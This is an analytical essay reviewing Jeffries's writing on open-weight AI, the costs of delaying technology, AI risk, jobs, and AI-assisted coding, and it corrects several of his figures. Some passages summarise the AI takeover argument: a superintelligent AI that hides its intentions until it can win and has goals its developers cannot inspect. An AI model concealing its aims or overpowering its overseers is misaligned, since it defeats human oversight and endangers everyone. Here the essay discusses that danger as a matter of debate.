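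The signatories concede more than he did. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the company's reply that it had never sought a ban and wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted that wide access always favours the defence. In biology, he argued, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine programme takes years.

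*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the same loss of control. It argues that export controls, the remedy Eshoo had wanted in 2022, can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that a law can't both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any open model whatever the government learns about it, and that supporters of open models would rather avoid choosing between the two.

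Jeffries's picture of an organised campaign against open models now looks doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post by a blogger who takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral. A few have proposed rules that would in effect rule out open weights, but the blogger knows of none that makes this a main focus of its work. The post describes the movement in 2026, and it may have been more hostile when Jeffries was writing.

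Its author even accepts a version of Jeffries's argument about learning from use, reasoning that criminals will probably do limited damage with open models before they can do enormous damage, so governments will have time to react. The author does not extend this to a superintelligent AI, because it would hide its intentions until it could win, and admits that bioterrorism might also come without a smaller attack first.

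## The later essays: technological optimism and working with AI

Jeffries had moved on to other subjects in his newsletter by 2026, when technology companies were signing open letters about open weights. In 2025 he wrote mostly about what societies lose when they slow technology down. He then described how he uses AI to program and write.

### Five essays and their readers

In June 2026, Reletter listed the newsletter's five latest issues with their opening lines. It rounded their ages to months or years, so the dates below are approximate. The two unlabelled numbers beside each essay are probably likes and comments, in the order Substack usually shows them.

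| Essay | Approximate date | First number (probably likes) | Second number (probably comments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "American Decel" | Mid-2025 | 18 | 5 |
| "Sabotaging the Miracle Machine" | August 2025 | 10 | 2 |
| "If We Build It, Everyone Lives" | October 2025 | 49 | 3 |
| "AI Writes 100% of My Code and 0% of My Code" | November 2025 | 29 | 2 |
| "The Craftsman Table and the IKEA Desk" | January 2026 | 10 | 1 |

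If so, the essay with the most likes was not the one with the most comments, and even five comments are too few to call a debate. We can't tell from these numbers which of Jeffries's essays are the most popular, because these five are only the newest of 149. The numbers also don't count people who read an essay without responding. "If We Build It, Everyone Lives" responded to a book published a month earlier, so some of its readers may have come because they were interested in the book.

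The newsletter's 149 issues over four years average about three a month, but Reletter describes it as monthly, and the last five issues came out about every two months. Substack lets writers import old posts from other platforms, so the total may include essays that Jeffries first published on Medium. In June 2026 the newest issue was five months old.

Jeffries's subject changed a good deal between 2022 and 2026. He began by defending his employer's decision to delay a model, and a year later he was campaigning for open models in general. By 2025 he was defending nuclear reactors and genetically modified rice as well as AI, and by the end of that year he was writing as a user of AI tools. The five latest issues include none from 2024, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks.

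Jeffries still supported openness but began to use the word more broadly. *A memo from the future*, an essay in his Freethink series "Clear Windows", imagines life in 2069, when people have computers in their heads and a pill cures cancer overnight. He credits this future partly to openness, by which he means visas, trade routes and free argument as well as technology. He says Athens, Rome and Song China flourished while they were open and declined when they closed. Rome is an awkward example because it acquired much of its land and many of its people by conquest.

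### Counting what delay costs

"Decel" is slang for someone who wants to decelerate technology. "American Decel" opens with the complaint that Americans were promised flying cars and moon colonies and got "idiots dancing on TikTok". Jeffries asks what went wrong, then imagines a different timeline. "Sabotaging the Miracle Machine" opens with a similar alternative, a 2025 that has supersonic travel and no climate crisis. Freethink published *Technophobia has a body count*, which has almost the same first lines and is probably a version of that essay.

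The Freethink essay asks what the world would be like if protest or regulation had not held back a technology. The difference between that world and ours is the opportunity cost of the delay, meaning the value of what people gave up. Jeffries thinks activists publicise the harm a technology might do and ignore this cost because nobody can see it.

He is right that officials who want to avoid blame tend to be too slow. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and their families can sue. If the regulator takes five extra years to approve a good one, people die in the meantime, but few of their families will know that the drug could have saved them.

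But a full account of a delay also has to subtract the harm that it prevented:

net cost of delay = benefits lost − harm avoided.

Nobody can observe either quantity. The benefits lost depend on what would have happened otherwise, and a writer can imagine that to be as good as he likes. Jeffries imagines a supersonic plane that flies from New York to Los Angeles in 30 minutes. To cover the roughly 3,900 kilometres in that time, it would have to average nearly 8,000 kilometres an hour, more than three times Concorde's cruising speed. Fear of sonic booms did hold back supersonic flight, but removing that fear would not have been enough to produce a plane this fast.

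### Nuclear power as a test

Nuclear power is his best example because he can put numbers on it. He writes that, according to researchers from NASA and Columbia University in 2013, America's reactors had prevented 1.8 million early deaths from air pollution and 64 gigatonnes of greenhouse gas emissions since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. He says two or three times as many reactors would have prevented another two to four million deaths.

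The 64 gigatonnes can't be right for the United States alone. American reactors generate about 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and a coal plant emits about 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide for each kilowatt-hour. Replacing coal with all that nuclear power would save

800 billion kWh × 1 kg = 0.8 gigatonnes a year,

or about 34 gigatonnes in the 42 years to 2013, even if the whole fleet had been running from the start. The study, by Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen, in fact counted reactors all over the world. The United States has produced roughly a third of the world's nuclear electricity, so its share of the deaths prevented would be about 600,000. Doubling or tripling the American fleet would then have saved another 600,000 to 1.2 million people, a third of what Jeffries suggests.

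That is still a great many people. He compares them with fewer than 2,800 deaths from nuclear energy, a figure that leaves out deaths from any accidents that strict regulation prevented. Some estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl alone run to tens of thousands. But to cancel out 600,000 lives saved, extra reactors would have had to kill more than 200 times as many people as his figure, which is hard to believe of American designs even under looser rules. His conclusion about lives saved therefore holds after the correction, even allowing for the accidents he left out.

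Jeffries overstates how much nuclear power could have done for the climate. He writes that if the United States had built a mostly nuclear grid like France's, global temperatures would have stayed steady and "there'd be no climate crisis". The world now emits more than 50 gigatonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Over four decades, all the world's reactors saved little more than one year's emissions at today's rate. A larger American fleet would have helped, but most emissions come from other countries and from sources other than power stations.

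Jeffries also puts too much of the blame on activists. He says the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island helped freeze construction, but by his own account the last groundbreaking for decades was in 1977. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly by then, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. He quotes James Pethokoukis's book *The Conservative Futurist* in support of technological ambition. According to *Accelerating to Where?*, a review in The New Atlantis, Pethokoukis thinks many causes of America's wider slowdown were beyond anyone's control, partly because inventors had already made the easiest discoveries. But he also considers the damage at least partly self-inflicted and cites the turn against nuclear power as one example, which supports part of Jeffries's case.

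AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* draws a different lesson from the same history. It argues that harsh regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society keeps progressing, and that AI could plausibly go the same way. Jeffries claims that each invention is a rung on a ladder, so a roadblock anywhere stalls "the whole operation", but American reactor building stopped for more than 30 years, and in that time engineers developed the personal computer, the internet and modern AI. He could reply that AI, unlike a power station, helps with research in every other field. If so, stopping it would do more harm than stopping nuclear power did, but he would need to argue for that directly instead of relying on the history of reactors.

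### Stem cells, rice and vaccines

His other examples are less convincing. In 2001 President Bush restricted federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any kind of tissue. Jeffries cites a 2011 paper that estimated a delay of at least five years in the first human trials for one kind of blindness and for Type 1 diabetes. That estimate is specific and concerns the research Bush restricted. But Jeffries also cites existing treatments for leukaemia and sickle cell disease, which use cells from bone marrow or blood, and a 2024 heart trial, which uses cells from umbilical cords and which he presents as a future treatment. The restriction did not cover any of those cells, so the heart trial provides little evidence of how much it held back embryonic research.

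Scientists modified Golden Rice to supply vitamin A because vitamin A deficiency blinds about half a million children a year. Jeffries says the crop was advanced enough to matter by 2005, but the first country to approve it for commercial growing, the Philippines, did so only in 2021 and withdrew the approval three years later. Reason, a libertarian magazine, ran a headline that blamed Greenpeace for the deaths of more than 100,000 children. Opponents of the crop say ordinary research problems caused much of the delay. Any estimate of the toll depends on guesses about when the rice would have been ready without the protests and how many families would have eaten it.

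Jeffries does weigh a harm against a benefit when he discusses vaccines. In a trial of an HIV vaccine based on mRNA, the technology behind some COVID-19 vaccines, between 7% and 18% of participants developed hives. Jeffries asks who wouldn't prefer hives to dying of AIDS. But a healthy volunteer is accepting a modest chance of hives now in return for a lower chance of catching HIV later, which may be well worth it for someone at high risk but not for someone at almost none.

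He also chose only technologies that he thinks people feared too much. A fuller account would include delays that prevented harm. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an American drug regulator, held up the approval of thalidomide, a sedative that went on to cause severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Jeffries also repeats an estimate that American output would be $54 trillion a year, instead of $27 trillion, if rules had stayed at their 1949 level. That estimate should be weighed against the benefits of the rules made since then, which include the clean air laws that cut pollution from coal plants. He counts the deaths from that pollution when he writes about nuclear power.

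### "If We Build It, Everyone Lives"

The title of this essay reverses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that companies train AI systems but cannot choose or reliably inspect the goals that result. In their view, an AI much more intelligent than people would pursue those goals, whatever they were, would have no reason to leave humanity the resources it needs to live, and would win any fight. Because nobody would survive the first failure and get a chance to correct it, they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system.

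Jeffries opens his reply by criticizing the temperament of the people he is answering, writing that only some kinds of people could "see a miracle and call it a monster". He also reminds readers how fortunate they are to be alive now. That reminder is a fair warning against treating every invention as a threat. But pessimists can be right, and past improvements in people's lives don't show whether developers can control an AI's goals.

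Jeffries gives more relevant answers in his Freethink essays. In *Technophobia has a body count* he repeats his 2023 argument that people make technology safe by using it and learning from its faults, "never by outlawing the lab itself". Yudkowsky and Soares deny that this applies to an AI that could kill everyone the first time it fails. Jeffries also expects AI to hit limits, because every exponential curve eventually flattens. AI progress surely will flatten somewhere, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that this happen well above human ability, and Jeffries gives no reason why it should happen lower.

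The argument from lost benefits does have real force when applied to AI. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would end all death. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, so each year of delay would mean 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A year's delay would save more of the people now alive than it lost only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if the medical benefits were smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares think a halt would reduce the risk by far more than that, while Jeffries thinks it would reduce the risk little or not at all, because safety comes from building AI. They therefore disagree mostly about whether researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer, and living standards since the Viking age have no bearing on that question.

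### Whether AI will take the jobs

Freethink presents "Clear Windows" as honest about the downsides of technology, and Jeffries comes closest to that description in *No, AI won't take all the jobs. Here's why*. *AI Can Only Steal Your Job If You Tell It How* (2025), a blog post that cites the essay, dates it to 12 September 2025 and calls for sustained public spending on retraining, a remedy Jeffries does not discuss.

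Jeffries argues that companies run into three bottlenecks when they try to automate work. Someone has to describe the task clearly, which is difficult when people don't know what they want until they see it. Someone has to keep trying until the result is right, and AI might succeed the first time or fail for three days. Someone also has to check the result, which he considers the hardest part because only a person already good at the work can do it. A company that uses AI to translate an advertisement into French needs a French speaker to check whether the slogan is clumsy or obscene.

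This is the most useful idea in his later work, and it comes from experience, but it is hard to reconcile with his best evidence. He cites a study of more than 5,000 call centre workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average and helped the least experienced most. If novices gain most, some kinds of AI help don't need an expert to check them. The study also didn't measure employment, and a call centre that handles 14% more calls per worker needs fewer workers unless the number of calls rises.

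His second argument is that most companies will find people cheaper than AI once AI subscriptions are no longer subsidized. Jeffries writes that three engineers at his AI company use about $8,000 worth of AI a month at metered prices, although their subscriptions cost only $600. His own figures suggest otherwise, since they come to about $2,700 for each engineer and the median American software developer earns about $11,000 a month. Even at full price, the AI pays for itself if it saves a quarter of the engineer's time.

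Jeffries predicts that an agent working around the clock will cost between $5,000 and $20,000 a month. But it would work about four times as many hours as a person, so the person would be cheaper only if each hour of the agent's work were worth much less. That may be the case, given the mistakes he describes, but then people would keep their jobs because of those mistakes, and the agent's price would matter little.

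Finally, Jeffries draws on the history of work. Economists call the belief in a fixed amount of work the "lump of labour fallacy". He points out that banks hired more tellers after cash machines arrived, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Teller numbers later fell as customers moved to online banking, so the increase in jobs did not last.

*The age of industrialized imagination* applies the same reasoning to film and games, and predicts more working artists. In his memo from 2069, Jeffries says teams of 50 can already do what once took 500. If that were true everywhere, studios would have to make ten times as many films and games to employ as many people. Cheap production makes that possible, but audiences have limited time to watch and play. Dramatica's *industrialized imagination x narrative intelligence* praised the essay and linked it to the company's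 storytelling software, but did not address this problem.

Jeffries is most convincing in the jobs essay when he argues that AI won't take *all* the jobs. As he says, some people will always prefer a human barber or waiter. But AI could still take a large share of the other jobs, or wages could fall in the ones that remain.

### All of the code and none of it

"AI Writes 100% of My Code and 0% of My Code" reports that almost every senior engineer Jeffries knows is "writing very little code" because AI models write it for them. He says this was not true six months earlier. A story in the jobs essay probably explains the apparent contradiction in the title. The programmer Victor Taelin wrote a full specification for a program, let AI work on it for three days and typed no more than 1% of the code himself. Taelin said the AI had done 95% of his job as measured by his time, but 0% in another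 sense, because it got stuck unless he stepped in every 30 minutes.

Other programmers were reporting the same change. In September 2025 Willison (2025) reported an estimate by Armin Ronacher, who created several widely used programming tools, that AI had written over 90% of one component at his new company. Willison thought the estimate notable because such claims had mostly come from people selling AI. Ronacher also warned that agents easily produce systems that seem to work but whose behaviour nobody quite understands. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the turning point to November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI could suddenly solve much harder problems. He stopped writing code by hand around then, after almost four decades. Jeffries's essay names slightly older models, so he noticed the change early.

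It also means that parts of his jobs essay aged quickly. He compared AI coding to a slot machine in September, and two months later better models replaced the ones he was describing. Taelin's 30 minutes likewise reflects the tools he had. By January 2026, some leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all of their code, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026).

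Claude Cowork, a tool Anthropic made for people who don't program, is a good test of Jeffries's title. Boris Cherny of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that his team built it in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. That supports the "100%", but the "0%" is harder to judge. A team still decided what to build and when it was good enough to release, and Cherny's figures don't show how much of the time went on checking. He was also praising Claude Code, which Anthropic sells. The project does show that a product can go from idea to release in days even if people keep all the decisions Jeffries thinks they will keep.

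Checking AI's work can also fail. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a senior engineer who had moved from writing code to instructing agents, then changed his mind after features he had made with Claude Code crashed his company's product. He was the kind of expert Jeffries would put in charge of verification. Thomas Ptacek, a developer whom Michigan Public (2025) interviewed, can judge AI code quickly when he has written something similar many times. Engineers lack that advantage when they ask for something unfamiliar, and they may slowly lose it even for familiar code if they stop writing code themselves.

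In "The Craftsman Table and the IKEA Desk" Jeffries turns to prose, saying that he loves writing and has come to love writing with AI too, which has completely changed how he works. In the subtitle he adds that AI "Didn't Change it At All", the same paradox as in the coding essay. The furniture presumably stands for two kinds of writing, one that deserves a craftsman's care and one that only has to be serviceable. He had drawn a similar line in the jobs essay, where he expected AI to take over routine internal documents because they are easy to check and mistakes in them matter little. Programmers can at least run their code to see whether it crashes, but writers have to read an essay to check it.
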